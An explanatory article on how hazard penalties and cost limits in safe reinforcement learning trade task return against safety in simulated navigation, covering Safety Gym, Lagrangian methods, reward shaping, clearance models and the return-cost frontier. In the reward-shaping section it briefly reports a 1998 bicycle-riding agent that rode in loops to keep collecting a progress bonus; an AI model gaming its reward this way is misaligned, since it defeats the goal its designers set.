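# Safety penalties in simulated navigation: how the size of the penalty trades task performance against safety

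## What are a hazard penalty and the safety-performance frontier?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In simulated navigation, the agent steers a robot towards a target through a space containing places or objects the robot should not touch. A hazard penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the reward each time the robot touches one of these hazards. The penalty makes unsafe routes less rewarding, so the agent is less likely to learn them.

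Avoiding hazards usually takes time the robot could have spent on its task, so safer behaviour tends to lower the task score. The safety-performance frontier is the set of best available compromises between safety and task performance. The size of the penalty strongly influences which compromise the robot reaches. It may learn to cut through hazards, steer around them, or stop moving.

### A navigation agent and its reward

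Most research on this subject uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which a group based at Peking University published in 2023. The simplest task in both is Goal, in which a robot has to reach a marked circle on a flat floor. Each time the robot arrives, the circle moves to a new random place, until the episode ends after 1,000 time steps.

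The state is the full situation at one step, including the robot's position and speed and the locations of the goal and hazards. The agent receives only sensor readings of the state, called observations. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, these include 16 numbers for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for fragile objects called vases. These numbers work like a distance scanner around the robot. The action is what the agent does next. For the simplest robot, it is two numbers between −1 and +1, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

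The reward in Goal has two parts. Reaching the circle earns a bonus. In addition, every step earns

r = (D_last − D_now) β

where D_last and D_now are the robot's distances from the goal before and after the step, and β is a scaling constant. Researchers call such a reward dense, because the agent gets feedback at every step instead of only on arrival. On the way to any one goal these small rewards add up to β times the distance gained, whatever route the robot takes. A detour around a hazard therefore forfeits no progress reward. It costs time, and over 1,000 steps lost time means fewer goals.

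The return is the total task reward that the agent collects in an episode, without any penalty. J_R is the expected return, or the average over many episodes. Many algorithms also reduce the weight of later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its value. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines its objective with a discount. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, evaluates agents on undiscounted totals. Wherever no discount appears, J_R is the expected undiscounted total.

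### Cost, penalty and cost limit

Safety Gym records a cost c separately from the reward. The cost is 1 at each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a robot that spends 60 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards has a total cost of 60 for that episode. J_C is the expected total cost per episode.

To train an agent with a penalty, the designer replaces the reward r with the penalised reward

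r − λc

in which λ, the penalty coefficient, is zero or more. Over a whole episode the agent then maximises J_R − λJ_C. The coefficient works as an exchange rate: with λ = 0.5, each step in a hazard cancels half a unit of task reward. Return still means task reward alone, and this matters when comparing agents, since penalised totals under two different coefficients are not on the same scale.

A fixed penalty is a coefficient that the designer chooses before training and never changes. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use one in a baseline for *CRAX*, a recent benchmark of the same kind. The baseline trains PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the reward minus the cost. They point out that this method settles into a compromise with no guarantee of meeting any particular safety requirement.

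The alternative is to state the requirement directly. The designer sets a cost limit d, the highest expected cost per episode that he or she will accept, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A decision problem with limits of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in their experiments, which allows an unsafe interaction in 2.5 per cent of steps on average, and Tomilin and colleagues use the same figure. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy with no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half meets it exactly. Ray and colleagues also mention stricter limits on the probability of a high total, on the average of the worst episodes, and on the expected cost in each separate state. According to Tomilin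 and colleagues, practical work most often bounds the expected total.

Constrained problems bring the penalty back by another route. The Lagrangian method, a general technique for optimisation under constraints, looks for a balance point of

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

which the policy should make as large as possible and λ as small as possible. The coefficient, now called the Lagrange multiplier, grows when the policy exceeds its cost budget, so that the agent receives a stronger penalty for unsafe behaviour, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes. When cost falls below the limit, the coefficient shrinks again. This is an adaptive penalty. At any given moment the agent is still training on r − λc, because the term λd does not depend on what the agent does. The difference from a fixed penalty lies in how λ gets its value.

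OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine once, so reckless driving can remain profitable if trips pay well enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

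### The frontier between return and cost

Suppose that a robot could follow any of four policies on the same task.

| Policy | Expected return (J_R) | Expected cost (J_C) |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight through hazards | 20 | 60 |
| Steers around most hazards | 15 | 10 |
| Wanders, sometimes into hazards | 12 | 30 |
| Stands still in a safe place | 0 | 0 |

*Invented figures, for illustration.*

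Nobody would choose the wandering policy, since steering around hazards gives a higher return at a lower cost. The other three policies are on the frontier (also called the Pareto frontier), which is the set of return and cost pairs for which no other policy has both higher return and lower cost. Moving along the frontier improves one quantity but worsens the other, and the figures alone do not determine which point is best. A designer with a cost limit of 25 would pick the policy that steers around hazards, while one who could tolerate no contact would have to pick the robot that stands still.

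Nobody knows the true frontier in a real benchmark, because nobody can list every possible policy. Researchers plot the policies that their algorithms found, so a better algorithm can push the plotted curve outwards. *SHAPO* (2026) proposes a new training method and reports that the method expands the frontier of return against cost for each algorithm it modifies.

*SHAPO* plots its two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, against the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues also use the cost rate to compare agents that meet the cost limit. One such agent dominates another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The cost rate includes every accident during training, while J_C describes how a given policy behaves, so an agent can finish with a safe policy and still have a high cost rate.

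Neither measure records clearance, the robot's smallest distance from a hazard along its path. With a cost of 0 or 1, a near miss counts the same as passing far from the hazard.

### What the benchmark environments contain

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so even a simple turn requires coordinating both motors. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each, and it has to learn to walk before it can navigate.

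Each robot can face three tasks. Besides Goal, there is Button, in which the robot must press whichever of several buttons is currently highlighted, and Push, in which it must move a box into the goal area. The unsafe elements differ in how they behave physically:

| Element | What it is | Unsafe event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical substance | Entering it |
| Vase | A small movable block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
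| Pillar | A rigid, immovable obstacle | Touching it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |
| Wrong button | A button other than the highlighted one | Pressing it |

Hazards show the effect of a penalty most clearly because the robot can move through them, whereas a pillar blocks it even when collisions aren't counted. Without a penalty, an agent in the Goal task has no reason to avoid hazards.

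The tasks come in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and tests whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe elements, and level 2 has many more. In Safety-Gymnasium's version of Goal, level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, which does not count towards the cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the vases do count. Safety-Gymnasium's version of Push has two hazards and one pillar at level 1, and four of each at level 2. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of which contain unsafe elements. Each environment's name combines its robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1.

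The simulator rearranges the layout at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route. It has to learn a policy that responds to its sensors. J_R and J_C are therefore averages over many arrangements of obstacles.

The environment reports the cost separately from the reward. Ray and colleagues chose this separation deliberately, and Safety Gym leaves the researcher to set any penalty coefficient or cost limit. In their benchmark, a step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens, however many unsafe things happen in that step. In some CRAX tasks, the cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard region, so the same λ does not produce the same penalty as in Safety Gym.

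Safety-Gymnasium reused these robots, tasks and obstacles. Safety Gym needed a successor because it depended on mujoco-py, which linked it to the MuJoCo physics simulator and was no longer updated after 2021. Ji and colleagues connected their environments to MuJoCo directly. They also added two robots (Racecar and Ant), further tasks such as running in a circle, camera input, and settings with several agents, and they adjusted the models of Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate. Scores from the two suites may therefore differ slightly even where the environments share a name. Recent studies mostly use the newer suite, which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control, where actions are amounts of force or steering instead of choices from a short list.

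### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Researchers often describe a hazard penalty as a form of reward shaping. "Reward shaping" also has an older, narrower meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one.

In the narrower sense, shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn a task faster, without changing what counts as doing the task well. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it an extra reward for progress, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) counts this work among the early attempts at shaping that changed the optimal policy (the policy with the highest expected total reward) in unpredictable and harmful ways.

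Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For every move from a state s to a next state s′, add the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The notation here follows the lecture notes *Inverse RL*. The optimal policy stays the same because the added terms cancel along a path. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, so over a long discounted path only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts from s₀ receives that same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary. Without further assumptions about the problem, any other added term may make a worse policy optimal.

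The progress reward in the Goal task comes close to this form. With a potential of −β times the distance to the goal and no discounting, the formula gives exactly (D_last − D_now)β. This reward guides the robot towards the goal but does not favour one route over another.

A hazard penalty would not work in this form. If the potential were −λ inside hazards and 0 outside, then without discounting the robot would lose λ on entering a hazard and regain it on leaving, so driving straight through would incur no net penalty. The actual penalty subtracts λ at every step inside a hazard and never returns it. It is meant to change the optimal policy so that the robot avoids hazards instead of cutting through them.

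*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, observes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on reward terms without Ng and colleagues' guarantee. Without that guarantee, the size of the term matters. A potential-based term does not change the optimal policy at any scale, whereas doubling λ can.

### The problem of choosing the coefficient

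In the invented example, the choice of λ determines which of the four policies has the highest penalised total. With λ = 0.05, driving through hazards scores highest, at 17. With λ = 1, steering around them scores highest, at 5. With λ = 2, steering around them scores −5, and standing still is the best option.

The designer in the example can calculate this because the table gives the return and cost of every policy, but in practice these are not known in advance. A safety requirement usually takes the form of a limit, such as no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode, and a designer who uses a fixed penalty has to translate that limit into a coefficient. Ray and colleagues argue that there is no invertible map between the two that can be checked before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe.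 They also object that even a well-chosen fixed coefficient, which may eventually lead to a safe policy, does not ensure that the agent meets the safety requirement while it is still learning.

Ray and colleagues use these points to argue for constraints and cite three earlier papers where the problems appeared in practice, but their own experiments did not test for these problems. They compared agents that received no information about cost, which amounts to λ = 0, with agents whose algorithms worked towards a cost limit. They trained none with a fixed, nonzero penalty. Safety Gym's original results therefore don't show how wide the range of workable coefficients is or how sharply behaviour changes at its edges. A designer has to train an agent with a given coefficient and measure the cost to find out what that coefficient leads to.

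## How does a penalty change the path that an agent learns?

In the Goal task, a robot may have a hazard between it and the goal. The progress reward is the same whichever way the robot goes, so its choice depends on the penalty for driving through the hazard and the time lost by going round it.

### Crossing a hazard or going round it

Suppose that the robot usually earns a return of 25 over 1,000 steps, which is 0.025 per step. Crossing puts it inside the hazard for 8 steps, while the detour adds 10 steps to the trip. With these illustrative figures:

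- crossing loses 8λ in penalties;
- the detour loses 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 in return.

Crossing pays only while 8λ is less than 0.25, which means while λ is below 10 × 0.025 / 8, or about 0.03. More generally, the threshold is

λ* = mg / n

where m is the number of extra steps on the detour, g is the return the robot earns per step, and n is the number of steps inside the hazard. Discounting hardly changes the answer. With γ = 0.99, delaying all later reward by 10 steps loses about 0.24, the penalty for crossing shrinks to about 7.7λ, and the threshold is still about 0.03.

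A path around the edge of a single round hazard is at most 57 per cent longer than a path through its middle, because half the circumference of a circle is about 1.57 times its diameter. At constant speed, the detour adds fewer than 5 steps to an 8-step crossing. The example allows 10 extra steps because the robot also has to slow down and turn, and it may meet a second hazard on the way round.

If a detour is worthwhile at all, avoiding the hazard entirely is usually better than cutting through its edge. When the hazard lies squarely on the route, moving the path sideways shortens the stretch inside the hazard slowly at first, then quickly near the edge.

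With λ = 1, crossing loses 32 times as much as the detour. By this calculation, the agent should learn the same path with λ = 0.1 as with λ = 10, because both values are well above the threshold.

### A small penalty for indoor robots

In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding a small penalty where there was none. They trained a single policy, RING, to steer many different robots through simulated homes to a named object. The training used a million randomly generated robot bodies with different sizes and cameras, and the policy received no description of the body it was steering. The policy first learned to imitate expert routes and then improved through reinforcement learning.

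The reward had three parts. The robot earned progress reward whenever it came closer to the object than it had been before, earned 10 for finishing the task, and lost 0.01 at every step. In one version, Eftekhar and colleagues also subtracted 0.1 for a collision. Since a step costs 0.01, avoiding one collision is worth up to ten extra steps. They compared the two versions on 2,000 random bodies in 2,000 scenes:

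| Measure | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |
| Task success | 67.62% | 66.33% |
| Success score that counts collisions against the robot | 42.53 | 49.05 |

The penalty cut the collision rate by almost half, while task success fell by 1.3 percentage points. With 2,000 episodes per version, the drop in task success could easily be due to chance, but the rise in collision-free episodes is far too large to be. About two episodes in five still included a collision with the penalty.

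These robots could not pass through furniture, so a collision delayed them even without a penalty, because they had to move back and find another way. Eftekhar and colleagues describe a tall robot with a low camera that tried to go under a bed, hit it, and then went round. A robot that does not know its own size can also learn about it from a collision. The penalty discourages learning in this way, and Eftekhar and colleagues report that the resulting policy takes more conservative paths whatever the size of the body.

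### Why larger penalties still change paths

The detour calculation assumes that the robot follows its chosen path exactly, the hazard does not move, and there is a clear way around it. If any of these assumptions is false, raising λ further above the threshold can still change the path.

The agent's control is imperfect partly because training algorithms such as PPO choose each action with some randomness, so that the agent tries different actions and finds out which ones work. An agent that follows the edge of a hazard will therefore sometimes enter it. The expected penalty on such a path is λ times the expected number of steps inside the hazard, so a larger λ makes it worth moving farther away.

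artint.info's *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online textbook, illustrates this with a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. The shortest route may pass close to the stairs, but a random step there could be disastrous. The textbook also gives figures for a small decision problem in which going up leads to a dangerous state and going right avoids it:

| Share of random actions | Value of going up | Value of going right |
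|---|---|---|
| None | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| 10% | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| 20% | 7.90 | 9.27 |

The rewards and penalties are the same in every row, but the better choice changes between 10 and 20 per cent random actions. The first row comes from Q-learning, which learns the value of the best policy without random actions. The last two rows come from SARSA, which learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its random actions. PPO resembles SARSA in this respect, so an agent trained with it may learn to keep a distance that suits its noisy behaviour during training. That distance may be larger than the robot needs if the designer later turns the randomness off.

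A robot that steers accurately can still be hit by a moving obstacle. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, simulated crowds in which some pedestrians took account of the robot and others ignored it. The robot could see where people were but not which of them would make way. In tests with 20 pedestrians, its collision rate rose from 1 to 6 per cent as the average probability that a pedestrian would respond to it fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Its average path also grew slightly, from 19.8 to 20.5 metres. A gap may be wide enough only if the pedestrian steps aside, and a higher penalty makes it worth leaving room in case they don't.

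The threshold also depends on the layout. At level 1 of the Goal task, Safety-Gymnasium scatters the objects at random over a square three units wide, so several hazards can form a barrier. If the only clear route took 200 extra steps, the threshold for an 8-step crossing would be 200 × 0.025 / 8, or about 0.6, which is twenty times as high as in the first example. As λ rises, the best policy stops crossing in one layout after another, so its average cost falls gradually even though the change in each layout is abrupt. Where no clear route exists, the robot can only cross at the narrowest point or, if the penalty is large enough, stay where it is.

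### A simple model of clearance

An illustrative calculation shows how slowly clearance may grow with the penalty. Its assumptions do not come from measurements of a particular robot.

Let δ be the clearance that the robot aims for, and suppose that its chance of touching the hazard is exp(−δ/σ). The constant σ describes how uncertain the movement is: each additional σ of clearance divides the chance of contact by about 2.7. Suppose also that a contact lasts n steps, and that each unit of clearance costs k in lost return because the path is longer. The expected loss is

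λn exp(−δ/σ) + kδ

The first term falls as the robot moves away from the hazard, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best clearance:

δ* = σ ln(λn / kσ)

This holds when λn is greater than kσ. Otherwise extra clearance loses more than it gains, and the best clearance is zero. Since δ* depends on the logarithm of λ, multiplying the penalty by ten adds σ ln 10, or about 2.3σ, to δ*, whatever the starting value.

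For example, suppose σ = 5 cm, contacts last 4 steps, and every 10 cm of clearance adds one step worth 0.025.

| Penalty coefficient (λ) | Best clearance | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 cm | 3.1% |
| 1 | 29 cm | 0.31% |
| 10 | 40 cm | 0.031% |

Each tenfold increase in the penalty makes contact ten times rarer but moves the path by less than 12 cm. Someone watching the robot might barely notice the difference between the paths learned under two penalty coefficients, even if their accident rates are very different.

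The best clearance would grow at a different rate under other assumptions. Around a circular hazard, each extra centimetre of clearance lengthens the path by more than the one before, so the best clearance grows even more slowly. If obstacles sometimes make large, sudden movements, the chance of contact falls more slowly with distance, and the best clearance grows faster than logarithmically.

The calculation also assumes that the agent finds the best clearance. In the last row of the table, a robot touches the hazard about once in 3,000 passes. A training run may contain too few such accidents for the agent to learn that the extra distance is worthwhile.

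### Penalties at contact and penalties graded by distance

If the penalty applies only at contact, the agent loses no reward for a near miss, so it can learn to prefer a wider path only from occasional collisions. A penalty graded by distance starts before contact and grows as the gap narrows, so the agent has a reason to keep away even on runs without a collision.

Robots that move among pedestrians often train on a reward of this second kind. The one in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) depends on d, the smallest distance between the robot and any person during a time step:

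| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Contact (d below 0) | −0.25 |
| d from 0 to 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| Goal reached, with d at least 0.2 m | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The graded penalty is zero at 0.2 m from a person, 0.05 per time step at 0.1 m, and almost 0.1 per time step just before contact. Five steps at 0.1 m therefore reduce the reward as much as one collision. A policy trained on this reward has to account for the time it spends close to people as well as the risk of touching them.

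*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) gives the same values for contact and arrival, with a graded penalty inside 0.2 m. It also lists a common measure of discomfort, which counts the cases where a robot comes within 0.5 m of a person. The robot can therefore add to the discomfort count without losing any reward, as long as it stays at least 0.2 m away.

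The slope of the graded part varies widely between papers. *HEIGHT* (2024), which covers crowded spaces with fixed obstacles, uses d − 0.25 within 0.25 m, and Shen and colleagues use ten times that amount. Both subtract 20 for a collision.

| Reward | Penalty for contact | Largest graded penalty per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crowd-Robot Interaction* | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| *HEIGHT* | 20 | 0.25 | 80 |
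| Shen and colleagues | 20 | 2.5 | 8 |

A low ratio penalises closeness itself heavily, while a high one relies mostly on the contact penalty. The ratio does not account for how the last two rewards treat progress, however. Both normally give the robot 4 units for each metre it moves closer to the goal, but within 0.25 m of an obstacle the graded penalty replaces this reward. A robot that moves 0.1 m towards its goal while too close to someone therefore misses 0.4 units of progress reward, which in *HEIGHT* is more than the largest graded penalty. Because the total progress reward now depends on the path, the detour calculation would need an extra term for unrewarded progress.

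*DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this side effect by adding the parts of the reward together. The robot loses 20 for a collision and separately loses an amount that increases as the nearest obstacle gets closer. It can still earn progress reward while it receives the distance penalty.

A designer can also change the distance at which the graded penalty begins. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) replaces a fixed distance of 0.1 with 0.2 plus a score for how unpredictably each pedestrian moves. The robot can then pass closer to a person who walks steadily than to one who doesn't before the penalty begins. In the clearance model, this reward allows for a larger σ around unpredictable people, so the agent does not have to learn the difference from collisions alone.

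*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship simulator, takes a similar approach. Its clearance penalty depends on the distance between vessels, the width of the ship and the speed at which the vessels are approaching each other. The simulator also has a potential-based progress reward and penalties for collisions and for leaving the area. The paper notes that all three penalties change the objective.

### A comparison on a simulated arm

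Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, compared a larger contact penalty with a graded one. The task used a robot arm instead of a mobile robot, but the choice of path is similar. The arm had to move its tip to a goal past two upright pillars, each 30 mm in radius, and the straight line from the start to any goal crossed at least one of them. The tip could pass through the pillars, as a Safety Gym robot can pass through a hazard. Every step carried a penalty of 0.05 plus the remaining distance to the goal in metres, and each step inside a pillar added a further 0.2.

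The policy received the tip's position and velocity and the location of the goal, but no information about the pillars. Each pillar drifted at random by up to 15 mm around a fixed position. The agent could learn the fixed positions from experience, but it could learn about the pillars' size only from the reward. Hao trained the agent with 30 mm pillars and then tested it with thicker ones, up to 55 mm in radius. A policy would get past these only if it had learned to leave a wide gap instead of skimming the surface.

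Hao raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each of the higher values. Another group of agents kept the penalty of 0.2 but had an additional graded term. Within 80 mm of a pillar, they lost

1.5 × (1 − d/80)²

at each step, where d is the distance from the pillar's surface in millimetres. The term is 1.5 at the surface and inside the pillar, and it falls to zero at 80 mm. Safe success in the table is the share of attempts that reached the goal without touching a pillar.

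| Collision penalty | Runs | Average clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 plus graded term | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the contact penalty 25 times as large had almost no effect on clearance. A penalty of 10 did somewhat better and cut collisions with the 30 mm pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent of attempts. However, the ten runs with this penalty varied widely. Only three kept more than 20 mm of clearance, and only two succeeded safely in at least half of their attempts with the thickest pillars, whereas all 30 runs with the graded term did.

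The figures fit the clearance model only loosely. A 50-fold increase should add 3.9σ, so a gain of 7.7 mm would imply that σ is about 2 mm. The 25-fold increase should then have added about 6 mm, but average clearance rose by only 0.3 mm. Clearance at that setting had a standard deviation of 8.6 mm across ten runs, too much to distinguish slow growth from none. Hao points out that a penalty above 10 might still work, although a very large one could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

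The graded term also raises the penalty for being inside a pillar from 0.2 to 1.7 per step. This increase cannot explain the wider path, because even a plain penalty of 5 barely changed it. The full reward also penalized rising above the pillars, but agents with that penalty and no graded term kept only 8.4 mm of clearance.

A lack of information did not explain the arm's narrow margin either. In a further 20 runs without the graded term, Hao gave the policy the position and clearance of each pillar, but it still collided in 13.5 per cent of attempts with 30 mm pillars and 83.1 per cent with the thickest. Two other learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced a similar pattern to PPO, with about 8 mm of clearance under the contact penalty and 54 to 64 mm with the graded term.

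The graded term probably changed the route as well as the margin. At their average positions, the surfaces of the 30 mm pillars were 63.7 mm apart, so a tip moving midway between them would have had about 32 mm of clearance. The average clearance of 47.9 mm implies that the arm usually went around both pillars. Its path was 0.57 m long, about 19 per cent longer than the 0.48 m path without the term. It also failed to reach the goal in 5.7 per cent of attempts, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the area.

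Agents also learned to avoid collisions sooner when the penalty was graded. With the graded term, the typical run stopped colliding by the first check, after 15,000 steps. Without it, the median was 127,500 steps, and nine of the 30 runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000. This would be expected if the graded term gives the agent useful information before any contact, since the contact penalty gives none until a collision.

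All these runs let the arm continue after a collision. Ending the episode at a collision changes the effective weight of the penalty, and in preliminary runs that did this, agents without the graded term ended up colliding in every training episode. Hao let episodes continue so that the comparison would measure clearance instead of a failure to learn. The results therefore apply to obstacles that the arm could pass through for a small penalty, in a nearly fixed layout, unlike the random layouts of the Goal task.

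The weight of the graded term also affects the path. In a separate set of ten runs per setting, halving the weight from 1.5 to 0.75 reduced the clearance from 46.5 to 25.0 mm, and doubling it to 3 increased the clearance to 67.8 mm. The path was 0.52 m long at the lowest weight, 0.58 m at 1.5 and 0.76 m at the highest. Widening the penalised band also increased the clearance, from 25.3 mm with a 40 mm band to 56.5 mm with a 100 mm band. At the highest weight, collisions with the thickest pillars almost disappeared, but three of the ten runs never learned to reach the goal, and safe success with the original pillars fell to 55.6 per cent.

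## How does the size of the penalty pick a point on the frontier?

Every policy has an expected return J_R and an expected cost J_C, so we can plot it as a point with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. Good policies lie towards the top left, where return is high and cost is low, and the frontier is the upper-left edge of the set of achievable points. Training an agent on r − λc aims to find the policy that maximizes J_R − λJ_C, and we can use simple geometry to find where on the frontier that policy lies.

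### The penalty as a slope

All policies with the same penalised total T satisfy

J_R = T + λJ_C

On the graph, this is a line of slope λ that crosses the vertical axis at height T. A larger T moves the line up without changing its slope. The best penalised total is therefore the T of the highest line that still touches the set of reachable points, and the optimal policy is at the point where they touch.

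With λ = 0, the line is horizontal and touches the highest point of the set, where return is greatest regardless of cost. A larger λ makes the line steeper, and the point of contact moves down and to the left, towards lower cost and lower return.

Where the frontier is a smooth curve, its slope at the point of contact equals λ. The slope is the extra return available for one more expected hazard step. If it were above λ, the agent could gain by accepting more expected hazard steps, and if it were below λ, by accepting fewer.

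For a detour, the slope of the frontier is the return given up per hazard step avoided. This is the threshold calculated earlier, about 0.03 for a single hazard and 0.6 for a long barrier, so an agent with λ = 0.1 should go round the single hazard but cross the barrier. If the agent can decide each case separately, then as λ rises it first takes the detours that give up the least return per hazard step avoided, so the frontier gets steeper as the number of hazard steps falls.

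In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) use the slope to describe how restrictive a cost limit is. Lowering the limit slightly reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat. The λ in their experiments does not equal the slope, because their algorithm also multiplies the cost gradient by a scaling factor that changes during training.

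### Why a larger penalty cannot raise the cost

Take two penalty coefficients, λ₁ and a larger one, λ₂. Let the optimal policy for λ₁ have return R₁ and cost C₁, and let the optimal policy for λ₂ have return R₂ and cost C₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own coefficient:

- R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂
- R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

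(λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₁ must be at least as large as C₂. The larger penalty cannot lead to a higher cost. Rearranging the inequality for λ₁ then gives

R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0

so the larger penalty cannot lead to a higher return either. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved the same result for long-run averages of reward and cost.

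The argument applies to any robot, any hazards and any shape of frontier, provided that training finds the optimal policy for each coefficient. If each trained policy instead falls short of the best penalised total by up to ε, the same addition shows that raising the coefficient from λ₁ to λ₂ can increase the cost by at most 2ε / (λ₂ − λ₁). With ε = 0.5, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 could increase the cost by as much as 10 steps per episode, while raising it from 0.5 to 5 could increase it by only about 0.2. A designer who tries closely spaced coefficients may therefore find that a larger penalty gives a higher cost, even though the theory is correct.

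A policy that is optimal for some λ has the highest return of any policy with the same cost or less. If another policy had a higher return at no higher cost, its penalised total would also be higher, so the first policy would not be optimal. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, an early paper on multipliers, calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, for any function over any set of choices. However, the method may fail to find one.

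### An example with three policies

Suppose that a robot has only three policies, with these invented figures:

| Policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25 | 50 |
| Careful | 15 | 20 |
| Still | 0 | 0 |

The fast, careful and still policies have penalised totals of 25 − 50λ, 15 − 20λ and 0. The fast and careful policies tie when 10 = 30λ, at λ ≈ 0.33. The careful and still policies tie when 15 = 20λ, at λ = 0.75. Between those values, the careful policy is best.

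| λ | Fast | Careful | Still | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 11 | 0 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Careful |
| 1 | −25 | −5 | 0 | Still |

The two thresholds are also the slopes of the lines between neighboring policies. The line from still to careful rises by 15 over a cost of 20, a slope of 0.75, and the line from careful to fast rises by 10 over a cost of 30, a slope of about 0.33. A line with any slope between these two touches the frontier at the corner where they meet, which is careful. Changing λ within this range therefore doesn't change the best policy, so doubling the penalty from 0.35 to 0.7 would have no effect on it.

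### A compromise that no penalty selects

If careful's return drops from 15 to 9, careful beats fast only when λ is above 16/30 (about 0.53) and beats still only when λ is below 9/20 (0.45). No λ satisfies both conditions. The best policy switches from fast to still at λ = 0.5, where both score 0 and careful scores −1.

Careful is still on the frontier, and it is the best of these three policies that meets a cost limit of 25. But the designer cannot obtain it with any fixed penalty.

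The range of λ that selects careful depends on how far its point lies above the straight line from still to fast. At a cost of 20, that line has a return of 10.

| Careful's return | Values of λ that select careful |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.5 only, in a tie with fast and still |
| 9 | None |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that some weighted sum can select. This is narrower than the geometric convex hull, which would also include the lower edge of the set of points. The survey's weights are positive and add up to 1, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of two thirds on return and one third on avoiding cost. When the agent must keep to one policy, the frontier can include policies that are not on the hull, such as the careful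 policy with a return of 9.

One example is a mining company with three possible sites. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and the third yields some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves more customers, even though no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable.

### Mixing policies across episodes

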